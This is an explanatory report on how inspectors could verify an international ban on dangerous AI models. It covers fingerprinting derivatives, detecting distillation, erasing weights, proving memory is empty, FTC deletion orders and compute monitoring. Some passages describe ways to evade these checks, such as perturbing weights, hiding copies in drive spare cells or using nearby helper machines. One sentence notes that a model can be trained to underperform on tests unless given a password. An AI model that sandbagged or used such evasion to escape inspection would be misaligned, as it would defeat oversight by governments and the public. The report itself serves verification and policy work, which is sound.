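A developer may have to declare a model that it wants to keep secret, and the hash lets it do so without revealing the file. SHA-256, a widely used method, mixes each block of a file in turn into a running result and ends with 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Anyone with the file can repeat the calculation. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash, or to make a second file with the same hash.

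A developer can commit to a model without revealing it by giving inspectors the file's hash on the day of the declaration and keeping the file. Months later, the inspectors examine the model in a room that both sides control and compute the hash themselves. If the two hashes match, the developer hasn't swapped the declared model for a less dangerous one. The developer can also cut a one-terabyte file into a million pieces, hash each piece, and then hash the results in pairs until a single hash remains. Inspectors can later check any piece against that final hash using about 20 intermediate hashes, which exposes only a millionth of the model.

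A matching hash doesn't prove that the file is the model the developer uses. The file might even contain random numbers. Inspectors would have to run it and compare it with what is running in the data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests doing both inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code approved by both sides. The paper warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

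Hashes also go out of date with every change to the file. Flipping any one of the eight trillion bits in a one-terabyte model produces an unrelated hash, usually with no noticeable effect on the model's answers. Saving the same weights in another format changes the hash too. A hash therefore helps inspectors recognise a model only if its owner cooperates, because an owner who wants to disguise the model can change its hash in minutes.

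### Declaring each family

A treaty could instead ban a model together with all its derivatives. States would declare the derivatives they know of. That list would go out of date within a day, but the ban would also cover any new derivative from the moment someone made it.

Drafters would have to decide which derivatives count as part of a banned model's family. In 2023 the developers of Vicuna, a derivative of LLaMA, published only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's, because of Meta's licence. The file of differences was useless alone, but anyone who had LLaMA could add the two to get Vicuna. A sensible definition would cover such files.

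Models of different sizes are a harder case because developers often train a small and a large model with the same methods but without copying weights from one to the other. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) sorts more than 110 pairs of models into those with independent origins, those from the same series and those derived from a common base model. Earlier tests recognised a common base but often confused the first two groups. The paper's method separates them better by comparing how the overall size of the weights changes from layer to layer. Inspectors could use this to identify a smaller model from the same series as a banned one, but the treaty would still have to specify whether the smaller model is also banned.

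### Recognising a derivative from its weights

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found that the order of a model's internal units can be evidence of which model it was derived from. Each layer contains thousands of units, and shuffling them along with their connections does not change the model's answers. Their order comes from the random values at the start of training, and further training adjusts the units without reordering them.

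The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether paired units hold the same position in both models. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is random. With ten units, a random pairing would match every position about once in 3.6 million tries.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the same design and correctly identified all 69 pairs with a common ancestor. One of the models, Llemma, had received another 750 billion tokens of training, more than a third of the amount used for its ancestor, Llama 2. They also trained two models on the same data from different random starting points, and the test correctly classified them as unrelated.

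Someone could defeat this test by shuffling the units, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second one. It pairs the units of the two models twice, using different sets of numbers inside each layer, and checks whether the two pairings agree. It still detected a derivative after they had replaced a layer and retrained that layer from scratch. It also showed which layers Meta had kept when it cut down an eight-billion-parameter model to make a three-billion-parameter one. It has no mathematical guarantee on its rate of false alarms, though it behaved as expected on 141 pairs of unrelated models.

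He, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a simpler fingerprint in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*. They take one table of weights from each layer and calculate how evenly its effect is spread over different directions. They then average the results within each of eight groups of layers, which reduces the model to eight numbers. To compare two models, they correlate the two sets of numbers and square the correlation, which gives a similarity between 0 and 1.

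In a first set of 29 pairs, no unrelated pair scored above 0.23 and no related pair scored below 0.91. In a larger set of 120 pairs, the fingerprint correctly matched 90% of related pairs at a threshold of 0.9, but it also flagged 4.4% of unrelated ones. At that rate, inspectors who compared 10,000 unrelated models with a banned one would wrongly suspect about 440 of them.

The fingerprint is also fairly easy to disturb. In a test by He and colleagues, altering a derivative's weights along the directions the fingerprint depends on most lowered its similarity to the original to 0.89. The change made the model only about 3% worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts text, a loss that a state hiding a banned model would probably accept.

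### Recognising a derivative from its outputs

If a company offers a model only as a service, inspectors may be able to see its outputs but not its weights. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) tested whether a suspect model was derived from another model by giving both the same random prompts and counting how often they chose the same next token. They compared the suspect with control models that were not its ancestors in the same way. If the suspect agreed with the possible parent significantly more often than with any control, they concluded that it was derived from that parent.

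They tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95% of the models they reported as derivatives were derivatives, and they found 80 to 90% of all the derivatives. Using more prompts found more derivatives but also produced more false alarms, because models trained on similar data tend to agree. The choice of controls mattered even more. With four random controls on the more varied of their two collections, fewer than 10% of the reported models were derivatives.

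The largest model in these experiments had four billion parameters, one seven-hundredth as many as Kimi K3. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that nobody was trying to fool the test. Heavy retraining can hide a relationship even when nobody intends it to. Zhu and colleagues compared models' outputs directly and found that CodeLlama, a derivative of Llama 2, was further from Llama 2 than two independently trained models were.

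Most of these tests can show that two models are related but not which came first. If a state makes a lawful model from Llama 2 and another developer makes a banned model from Llama 2, Zhu and colleagues' test would flag the two as related without showing that neither came from the other. *Witness Overlap* (2026) therefore treats finding a family of models and working out descent within it as separate tasks. According to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), an earlier method called MoTHer can recover the direction of descent, but it needs the weights. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that no clear level of similarity confirms descent, so a treaty would have to set one and accept some errors.

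### One model, compressed and trained further

Suppose a treaty bans Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A party to the treaty declares the model and provides its hash, then compresses the model to 4 bits per weight and trains the compressed version on computer code. Published experiments give a fair idea of which tests would still identify the model after these changes.

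| Test | After compression to 4 bits | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the file | No match | No match |
| Order of units (Zhu and colleagues) | Match in one comparable case | Match, even after 750 billion tokens |
| Eight-number fingerprint (He and colleagues) | Match, 0.93 | Match, 0.97 for a version trained on code |
| Agreement of outputs (Nikolić and colleagues) | No separate figure | Usually a match, with 10 to 20% of derivatives missed |

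He and colleagues measured compression and further training separately, so their figures don't show what happens when someone does both. Compression to 8 bits scored 0.91, slightly lower than compression to 4 bits, even though it alters the weights less. The score is therefore only a rough guide to how much a model has changed, and a second modification could lower it below 0.9.

The comparable case in the table is miqu, the leaked and compressed model that Mistral had made by training Llama 2 further. Zhu and colleagues' test still linked it to Llama 2, with a probability of coincidence too small for the computer's number format to represent. So a model that has been both trained further and compressed can still carry a clear trace of its origin, at least when nobody has tried to remove it.

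The party could also have planted an identifier in the model before the declaration, such as a hidden pattern in its answers. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) reports that nearly all of such a pattern survived further training and about 97% or more survived 4-bit compression, though removing many of the weights damaged it. An identifier would help an honest party keep track of its own models, but a party that planned to cheat could leave it out of its hidden copy.

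### Distillation

Suppose the party instead uses distillation, training a different model on several hundred thousand worked answers from the banned one. The new model contains none of the banned model's weights, so a ban on the family wouldn't cover it. Zhu and colleagues explicitly count a model distilled from another as independent.

Tests on weights can even point to the wrong model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples produced mostly with its R1 model. One of them started from a Qwen model, and the fingerprint from He and colleagues gives it a similarity of 0.98 to the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B. If a treaty banned R1 and allowed Qwen, inspectors using the fingerprint would conclude that this model belonged to the allowed Qwen family.

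Other tests check for distillation itself. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, measured how much better a suspect model, the student, predicts each possible teacher's answers than an earlier version of the student does. The teacher with the largest difference is the most likely source. In a controlled experiment with 19 students and four possible teachers, the method picked the right teacher every time. Without the comparison to the earlier version, it was right for only two students.

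Inspectors would therefore need an earlier version of the suspect model, which a party hiding the distillation could delete. Rawat and colleagues also studied only students with a single teacher. In *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) replace the earlier version with comparison models that the inspector trains, some on the teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers. They detected every distilled model at a setting meant to keep false alarms to 2%, but they tested only one teacher and one kind of student.

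Even with a perfect test for distillation, regulators would have to decide how much of it makes a model illegal. The web contains a lot of AI-written text, so a developer may train on a banned model's answers without knowing it. Rawat and colleagues had trouble finding clean examples for their experiments because modern models' ancestries are already so entangled. A rule against any trace of a banned model could outlaw a large share of otherwise lawful models, while a looser rule would allow some distilled copies.

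### Bans by purpose and lists for inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention's drafters faced a similar problem, since chemists can always make a poison that isn't on a list. The convention defines chemical weapons by purpose, so its ban covers unlisted poisons too. Its three lists of chemicals, called schedules, only determine what states must routinely declare and what inspectors routinely check.

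In March 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, was poisoned in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent. Using Novichok agents as weapons was already illegal, but they were not on any of the convention's schedules, so states had no routine duty to declare them. The convention's parties added them to the most restricted schedule in November 2019.

Some entries in the schedules cover whole families of chemicals. The entry that includes sarin describes a fixed core of atoms and the groups that may be attached to it. This description fits thousands of molecules. A chemist can tell whether a substance belongs to the family from its structure alone. But a family of models is defined by descent, so inspectors have to reconstruct a model's history, which its owner may have tried to hide.

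Laboratories identify chemicals by separating a sample into its components, breaking the molecules into charged fragments and weighing the fragments. They then compare the pattern of fragments with reference patterns of known chemicals. Every year the OPCW tests the laboratories it relies on, and a laboratory fails if it reports a chemical that wasn't in the test sample. Tests for whether models are related don't have to meet such a standard yet. A false-alarm rate of 4% would be far too high for an accusation against a state.

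A treaty on AI could copy the combination of a broad ban and a list. It would ban models with a particular dangerous ability and publish the hashes and fingerprints of those already known to have it. A match would trigger a declaration or an inspection, but a model that matched nothing on the list could still be illegal. The ban would cover distilled models without anyone having to prove where their ability came from.

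The weak point of a declaration is the measurement of a model's abilities. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of evaluating models as still in its early stages. A developer can also train a model to do badly on a test unless the prompt contains a password, whereas there is no equivalent way to make sarin appear harmless in a laboratory test.

### Declaring each machine

Declaring the chips that could run a model avoids the problem of recognising the model itself. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. A chip counted today will probably be in the same rack tomorrow, so most of the declaration would still be accurate.

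The chips' work changes every second, so Scher and Thiergart propose that data centres keep a register of it and that inspectors re-run a sample of that work on computers both sides trust. If 1% of the register's entries were false, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Inspectors could also check whether the recorded work accounts for all the available chip time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day. If inspectors can explain 98% of them, 4,800 a day remain unexplained. At the chip speed assumed in MIRI's draft treaty, those hours would take about 58 days to add up to a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's ceiling. But if a banned model needs eight chips, they are enough to run 25 copies around the clock from the first day. Records that are complete enough for inspectors to catch forbidden training may therefore leave far too much time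 unexplained for them to catch the use of a model that already exists.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into checking the declared uses of chips and checking that there are no undeclared ones. To check a declared use, verifiers would identify the models, data and code that ran on the chips, then test whether these comply with the agreement. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence: security features built into the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three, which depend on people, could start with little preparation. They expect that parties could get around the technical ones until much more research is done.

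The scheme is designed for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to leave smaller users alone, so it wouldn't cover a banned model running on one rented server.

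## Deleting weights and proving that they are gone

A developer required to eliminate a banned model could claim that it had deleted a particular file, that a particular machine no longer held the model, or that no copy existed anywhere. These claims need very different evidence. Companies routinely erase files by standard methods, and engineers have begun to test ways of proving that a machine is empty. A ban would need proof that no copy exists anywhere, and nobody knows how to provide it.

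### Erasing a file

When a user deletes a file, most computers normally remove only the record of where it is stored. The data stay on the disk until new data overwrite them, and until then recovery software can often restore them.

The main US standard for erasing data is SP 800-88, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose current version dates from September 2025. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) defines sanitization, the standard's term for erasure, as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". A method that stops a buyer of second-hand disks from recovering data may therefore not stop a state laboratory. The July 2025 draft sorts the methods into clearing, purging and destroying.

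Clearing a disk means writing new data over every location that a user can reach. This stops someone from recovering a file through the disk's ordinary connection, and usually makes recovery harder for laboratories too. Some organisations used to overwrite a disk as many as 39 times. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against this because it achieves very little, and recommend a stronger method instead.

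Overwriting is less reliable on solid-state drives. Their flash memory cells wear out, so each drive keeps spare cells and moves data around to spread the wear. New data may go to different cells and leave the old data intact. In the draft's example, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of physical capacity, but the user can reach only 900. The other 124 gigabytes could hold the largest LLaMA model of 2023, which takes up 65 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. After an honest attempt at overwriting, those cells would probably contain only scattered fragments of a model, but a dishonest owner who could alter the drive's internal software might hide a whole model there.

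Purging uses commands built into the drive, which can also reach the spare cells. It should prevent even an advanced laboratory from recovering the data, and the owner can often reuse the drive. But the owner has to trust that the manufacturer implemented the commands correctly.

Destroying the drive avoids that problem. It is also the closest equivalent to burning a mustard shell, since inspectors can note the serial number and watch the drive go into a furnace. Cruder methods can fail, because magnets don't erase flash memory and a bullet hole can leave parts of a disk readable in a laboratory. Shredding also becomes less effective as drives pack data more densely, so Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend it only for the least sensitive data.

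Cloud customers can't physically destroy the disk that holds their data, because it belongs to someone else and also holds other customers' files. Their only option may be cryptographic erasure, which means encrypting the data before storing them and later destroying the key. The encrypted data remain on the disk, but nobody can read them without breaking the encryption. Destroying the key typically takes a fraction of a second, however large the file is.

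The method works only if the encryption was on before the data first reached the disk and if the owner destroys every copy of the key, including backups. A common type of key has 256 bits, or 32 bytes, which makes it about 31 billion times smaller than a one-terabyte model. An honest owner has much less to erase as a result, but a dishonest one has much less to hide and could write the key on a slip of paper. Inspectors can't tell from the scrambled data whether anyone still has the key. (They would be better placed if they had shared control of it since the developer first encrypted the weights.)

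Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft says that after erasing a device, the owner should fill in a certificate with the serial number, the method, the tool, how the result was checked, and a signature. Staff usually check only that the tool finished without errors, and the draft doesn't ask them to sample the disk's contents unless their organisation requires it. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that if an organisation loses track of its devices, the certificates show only that it erased the listed ones.

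NIST's SP 800-88, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, is for owners who want their data gone and worry about what a stranger might recover. Under a ban, inspectors would have to worry about an owner who wants to keep the data, and a certificate signed by that owner would add little to the owner's word. A treaty would also need more technical detail than SP 800-88 provides. The final version refers readers to other standards, such as IEEE 2883, for every technique except cryptographic erasure, according to NIST's 2025 notice of the same title.

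### Proving that a machine is empty

A proof of secure erasure relies on the fact that a machine whose memory is full of new data has no room for a model. The inspector, called the verifier, makes the machine's operator, called the prover, fill the memory with data that the verifier can predict, and then checks that the data are there. "Memory" here includes both disks and the faster memory that chips work from.

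Computer scientists have studied memory-erasure protocols since 2010, mostly as a way to remove malicious software from cheap connected devices. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, tested seven of them on three small processors, using a laptop as the verifier. The protocols worked, though slow devices needed several seconds, and no protocol was best in every setting. The largest device had 440 kilobytes of memory. A one-terabyte model is more than two million times that size, so these results provide little evidence about how the method would work in a data centre.

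Amodo Design, an engineering company, tried the method on AI hardware in 2026. It adapted a protocol from *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024), according to samdorey's *Memory Wipes*. The protocol has three steps.

**Fill.** The verifier could send random data, but a full rack of Nvidia's GB200 machines would need about 500 terabytes, which would take two to three hours over a fast link. Instead, the verifier sends a short random seed, and the machine calculates the rest. Each memory location *n* gets a value called a label:

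L(*n*) = H(*n* ‖ L(*p*₁) ‖ … ‖ L(*p*ₖ))

H is a hash function, *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are earlier locations that feed into location *n*, and ‖ joins values end to end. Nobody can calculate a label without first calculating the ones it depends on. The verifier does the same calculation for the labels it plans to ask about and doesn't have to store the others.

To challenge the operator, the verifier asks for the contents of randomly chosen memory locations. Suppose a machine has 16 terabytes of memory and the operator has kept one terabyte for a model. One in 16 of the labels that should fill the memory is then missing, so each question has a 1 in 16 chance of exposing the operator. After 100 questions, the operator's chance of escaping detection is (15/16)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.2%.

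**Timeout.** The operator could throw labels away to make room for the model and recalculate them on request. To prevent this, the verifier rejects any answer that comes too late. Let *q* be the number of hashes a cheater can calculate before the timeout, and γ (gamma) the smallest number of hashes needed to rebuild a discarded label. The protocol is secure if

*q* < γ

In Amodo's worked example for ordinary working memory, the main processor calculated 40.9 million hashes a second. The company assumed that a question and its answer take one millisecond for the round trip, so *q* is 40,900. Its method requires γ to be a power of two, and the next one above *q* is 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A cheater would therefore need about 1.6 milliseconds to rebuild a label and would miss the deadline.

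The margin is fairly thin, since a processor 1.6 times as fast as the inspectors believed could rebuild the label in time. Graphics chips are a particular concern because they calculate some hashes much faster than the main processor. Amodo therefore used a different hash function for each kind of memory, so that graphics chips would help little in faking the contents of the main processor's memory.

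Inspectors could allow for faster hardware by choosing a larger γ, but the wipe would then take longer. To make labels hard to rebuild, the machine must calculate many intermediate values that it doesn't keep. If Amodo had used a single structure for 130 gibibytes of memory (about 140 gigabytes), the machine would have calculated more than 2,000 values for each one it stored and taken over 60 hours. The company instead divided the memory into many small structures, each just large enough to satisfy the condition.

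| Hardware | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer with 2 GB of working memory | Over 1.9 GB wiped, plus an attached drive | Measured |
| Solid-state drive of 1 TB | About 1 hour 35 minutes | Measured |
| One GB200 compute tray, without disks | 43 minutes | Scaled up from tests on other hardware |
| GB200 system with 15 TB of disks | Over 24 hours | Scaled up from the 1 TB drive |

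Disks are the slow part of wiping a compute tray, which is one shelf of a server rack, because a solid-state drive reaches its advertised speed only in short bursts. Amodo's test drive had an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second, but it slowed to between 70 and 180 after about 12 gigabytes. Writing to several drives at once might shorten the wipe. The technique is still new, and Amodo has already corrected its first published times, which left out part of the security requirement.

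A developer could probably accept losing a day to a full wipe when a ban took effect. A weekly wipe would take up a seventh of its working time, so inspectors couldn't use full wipes as a routine check.

### Assumptions behind the proof

A second computer could store the labels and answer the verifier's questions while the first one kept the model. Early protocols prevented this by isolating the device completely, for example in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (Trujillo-Rasua, 2019) proved that no protocol is secure against an attacker who can be right next to the verifier, but that a secure one exists for any minimum distance greater than zero. Bursuc and colleagues therefore replaced complete isolation with the assumption that any outside helper is too far away to answer in time.

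The assumption that no helper is close enough to answer in time is hard to satisfy in a data centre. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so under a one-millisecond limit, a helper 50 kilometres away could receive a question and return the answer with half the time to spare. Signals between machines in the same building take only microseconds, so inspectors could set a much shorter limit, but a machine in the next rack might still be close enough to help. Inspectors would have to unplug the network cables or wipe all the connected machines at the same time. They would also have to make sure that the answers came from the right machine, which Bursuc and colleagues leave to some other method, such as looking at the device.

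Part of the memory also stays unwiped, because it has to hold the program that does the wiping. Amodo expects this part to be less than one gibibyte, or 1.07 gigabytes. That is too small for a leading model but enough for one with two billion parameters at 4 bits each. In the worst case, a thousand trays with one gibibyte each would together have enough unwiped space for a one-terabyte model, minus whatever the wiping programs occupy.

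The spare cells in solid-state drives could be a bigger gap. If the 15 terabytes of drives in a GB200 system had the same share of spare capacity as the drive in the NIST draft, ordinary write commands would miss about two terabytes. That is enough to hold a leading model in a single machine, again if the operator could alter the drives' internal software. Inspectors could avoid the problem, and finish much faster, by having the drives removed and melted and then wiping only the working memory. Samdorey asks whether data centres could keep their storage apart from the compute trays, which would make this easier.

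Even a perfect proof of deletion covers only one machine at one moment. The operator could reload the model an hour later from a disk in another building. A wipe is more useful if inspectors then load approved software and monitor everything that enters the machine. Amodo proposes wipes for this kind of use, alongside devices that record network traffic and checks that re-run some of the declared work.

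### Why nobody can prove that every copy is gone

Barnett argues that deletion would not solve the problem of a catastrophically dangerous model, because a state that had deleted every copy might be unable to convince others that it had. If the developer had kept tamper-proof records from the first day of training, inspectors could watch someone erase every recorded checkpoint. But Barnett says the weights might still have leaked through a side channel, meaning that someone worked them out from physical signs such as a chip's power use. This would be very hard for a trillion weights, and Barnett raises it only as a possibility. A simpler worry is that someone copied the file before the inspectors arrived.

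Barnett therefore classes the creation of a model as almost impossible to reverse if the model could cause a catastrophe, help to build another that could, or become dangerous after modification. Once such a model exists, other governments should at least monitor what its developer runs and watch for weights leaving the building, though Barnett concedes that even this may not be enough. Preventing the training would be much easier. For a less dangerous model, governments might tolerate some chance of a hidden copy.

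One reply is that chemical inspectors have never proved that a country has no weapons left either. They couldn't prove it in Iraq and may never prove it in Syria, yet few people think the ban on chemical weapons was pointless. The Chemical Weapons Convention would not exist if governments had insisted on certainty.

The reply is right that certainty is the wrong standard, but a ban still needs searches that reduce suspicion. In the earlier example, each round of inspections had a 60% chance of finding a hidden chemical stockpile, so three rounds that found nothing cut the probability that it existed from 50% to about 6%. If each round had only a 1% chance of finding a hidden model, three empty rounds would cut the probability to 49%, and reaching 6% would take about 274 rounds. Both detection rates are illustrations, and 1% is generous, since a cheater would probably keep the disk far from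 any site that inspectors knew about.

The detection rate for a stored file is probably low. A disk fits in a coat pocket and leaves no residue where it was stored. Buying one raises no suspicion, unlike Iraq's order of growth medium. An unplugged disk uses no electricity and needs no guards or maintenance.

A hidden copy of a banned model is likely to have fewer witnesses than a chemical weapons programme, because only one employee needs to know about the copy, even though hundreds may know that their company trained the model.

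Deletion also leaves no remains for inspectors to examine. UN inspectors could dig up and identify most of the missiles that Iraq had destroyed without witnesses, but an erased disk looks the same whether it once held a banned model or other data. An honest developer that deleted its weights before inspectors arrived would have lost its best chance to prove that it had done so.

Training a leading model or running it for many users takes large data centres, so these activities are easier to detect than storing a copy. The comparison with chemical weapons therefore supports Barnett on stored copies. It gives weaker support to the view that a ban is hopeless, because a state with a secret copy still risks detection each time it uses the model on a large scale.

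### Orders to delete a model

American regulators already order companies to delete models, and rely mostly on sworn statements to confirm that they did. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, uses these orders to stop companies from profiting from data they obtained improperly. In one case it accused Everalbum, the company behind a photo storage app, of misleading users about face recognition and what happened to their photos when they closed their accounts.

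The FTC's settlement with Everalbum, *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, gave the company 90 days to delete any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with its users' biometric information, such as images of their faces. The settlement defined these models by their training data, so the FTC didn't have to identify them by name or compare their weights. The definition would probably also cover a new model that Everalbum had made by further training an affected one.

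Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted the models. It also had to submit a sworn compliance report after a year and keep records of its compliance. The FTC could ask for more reports and documents with ten days' notice, interview employees who agreed, and pose as a customer. But the order didn't require anyone to examine the company's disks or watch the deletion.

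The order let Everalbum keep anything that a court, a law or a government agency required it to preserve, including evidence for a lawsuit. Everalbum had to describe whatever it kept for this reason and, within 30 days after the requirement ended, swear that it had deleted the material. A ban on a dangerous model would need a similar rule, because people harmed by the model might need it as evidence in court. Each such case would leave a lawful copy in existence, perhaps for years.

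According to the law firm Mintz (2024), Everalbum, by then called Paravision, confirmed in a January 2022 report that it had deleted the models. Mintz concludes from the report that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. The report is the company's sworn statement, which is reasonable evidence of deletion but weaker than an inspector's observation. By the start of 2024, the FTC had used the same remedy in three more settlements, with the weight-loss company WW and its subsidiary Kurbo, the education platform Edmodo, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

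Deletion can come years after a company receives the data. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, which makes face recognition systems. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the photos. Nine days later it told the office of a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them. The FTC's settlement was with OkCupid and its parent company, and nobody accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai said it hadn't shared the data with anyone else, but it didn't say how long it had used the models, and it is unknown whether models derived from them survive elsewhere.

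The FTC may order deletion less often in future. Law360 reported that, on the day the agency announced the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", but added that all options remained open.

Sworn statements are useful because a person who signs a false one can go to prison, and a colleague who knows the truth can report it. They work best for a company that operates under one country's courts and has little to gain from keeping an old model. A treaty would have to deal with governments, which can order officials to lie and protect them afterwards. Iraq, for example, made false formal declarations to the UN about its weapons programs.

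### Orders to withdraw a model

A government can also order a developer to stop offering a model without ordering its deletion. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw its most powerful models, which drew widespread criticism, according to Digital Journal's *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026). *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that the government did this by placing export controls on the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in response to a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic shut off access on 12 June, days after releasing the models.

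The order took effect quickly because customers could only use the models through the company's service. Outsiders could confirm the shutdown by trying to use the models. But closing a service, like locking up a weapons stockpile, doesn't destroy anything. The weights remain on the company's servers, and the company can reopen the service just as quickly.

The European Commission has a similar power under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act. It can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce this part of the law since August 2026. "Withdrawal" and "recall" come from product safety law, and the Act defines them for AI systems, meaning products built on models. Withdrawal stops further supply, and recall aims to get the product back from its users or to disable it. Getting a file back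 achieves little, because the user who returns it still has a copy.

If the Commission asked Moonshot to withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights have been public since early November, Moonshot could close its own service to European customers, take down its download page and tell the companies that host the model under a commercial agreement to stop. National authorities in the EU have separate powers over AI systems that pose a risk, and could use them against European businesses that kept selling products based on the model. Together, these steps could remove the model from most of the open market in Europe.

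EU orders would not affect the copies that people had already downloaded, which Moonshot cannot disable, and a company outside the EU could keep offering the model to customers elsewhere. Barnett thinks authorities might still be able to stop the weights from spreading if a developer had shared them with only a small group, though it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody in the group had passed them on. An EU order could reduce the number of people who use a public model, but it wouldn't show how many copies remain.

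## Arrangements that do not depend on deleting every copy

If nobody can prove that every copy of a model is gone, a ban has to depend on something inspectors can check. Researchers have proposed controlling the training of models, the chips that run them, or the keys that unlock them. Governments could also let a supervised site keep one copy for research. A hidden copy could survive under any of these arrangements, so they are meant to prevent dangerous models from being built or, failing that, to make copies hard to use.

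### Preventing the training

Until someone trains a model, there are no weights to hide. The MIRI draft treaty therefore puts its main limits on training, which it would ban above 10²⁴ operations and monitor above 10²². Scher and colleagues consider these limits practical to verify because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

A developer who wanted to train in the monitored range would first have to report the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total computation. Inspectors at the site would check that the code used only methods from an approved list, and the American and Chinese inspectors would both have to agree in writing. Once training began, the treaty's technical body could ask for checkpoints, including the final model, and could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. (The inspectorate would then hold copies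 of its own and have to guard them.)

Inspectors would also look for unreported training. With the methods of 2025, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running one does. Inspectors could therefore require some data centres to use slow network cables, so that their chips could run models but not train them.

The argument for acting this early is that a limit set too low does much less harm than one set too high. If the limit is too low, people go without some useful models until the technical body raises it, whereas a limit that is too high may let someone train a dangerous model, and governments would then have to control every machine that could run it. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, so a developer could train a dangerous one without realizing it. Barnett expects no clear warning before such a point of no return and advises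 governments to act early.

That is a good reason for caution, but caution helps only if no dangerous model exists yet. In 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that running existing models did not obviously seem enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That assumption is harder to defend at the end of 2026, because models have improved a great deal and Barnett describes companies as racing to automate AI research. If a model that can do much of that research already exists, a limit on training comes too late to stop it from being built.

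Nuclear testing treaties are a precedent for limiting an activity instead of an object. The 1963 test ban left underground explosions legal because they were hard to detect. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons, which hindered the development of larger warheads. The computation used to train an AI model, like explosive yield, is an imperfect measure of danger, but outsiders have some chance of estimating it.

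The limit would weaken as better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Developers may also learn to spread one training run over many sites, each too small to require monitoring. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering their maximum size, but a lower maximum would bring more ordinary computer owners under supervision. A limit in one country would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

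### Controlling what runs on the chips

Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use. According to Barnett, inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as developing biological weapons, or check that chips run only approved models.

A list of approved hashes would exclude a slightly altered copy of a banned model, which a list of banned hashes would miss. Operators of lawful models would have a strong reason to leave their files unchanged, so that they still match the list. But developers would need approval for each new derivative, even a compressed version of a model already on the list.

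*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, describes how rival states could check such a list in existing data centres. Devices on the network cables, called taps, record the data that pass between machines and calculate a hash of each record. The operator keeps the records, and the inspectors receive only the hashes. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator has to load the matching records into an isolated group of computers. These computers repeat the recorded work and report only what both sides have agreed to disclose, such as whether the model was on the list. The operator can't substitute a harmless record because its hash wouldn't match.

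Cankaya expects automated systems to screen millions of jobs a day, enough to have a good chance of catching a banned model used in only one job in a million. A single detection would be enough to expose a government cheating in secret, but that risk deters only governments that care whether others catch them.

A failed check may also have an innocent cause, such as a hardware fault. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every mismatch as cheating, and Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning. But if they excused every mismatch, a cheat could always blame the equipment. Cankaya proposes testing the system first to learn which errors are normal, and agreeing in advance on increasingly thorough investigations. The paper is a working draft, and Cankaya asks specialists to point out its mistakes.

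Even a perfect system would cover only the chips that inspectors know about. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so inspectors would need to know about far more sites to enforce a ban on running it. If a model runs on eight chips, someone could split the chips from a 10,000-chip training centre among 1,250 sites and run the model at each. Inspectors could stop the training by finding one large centre, but they would have to find all 1,250 sites to stop the model from running.

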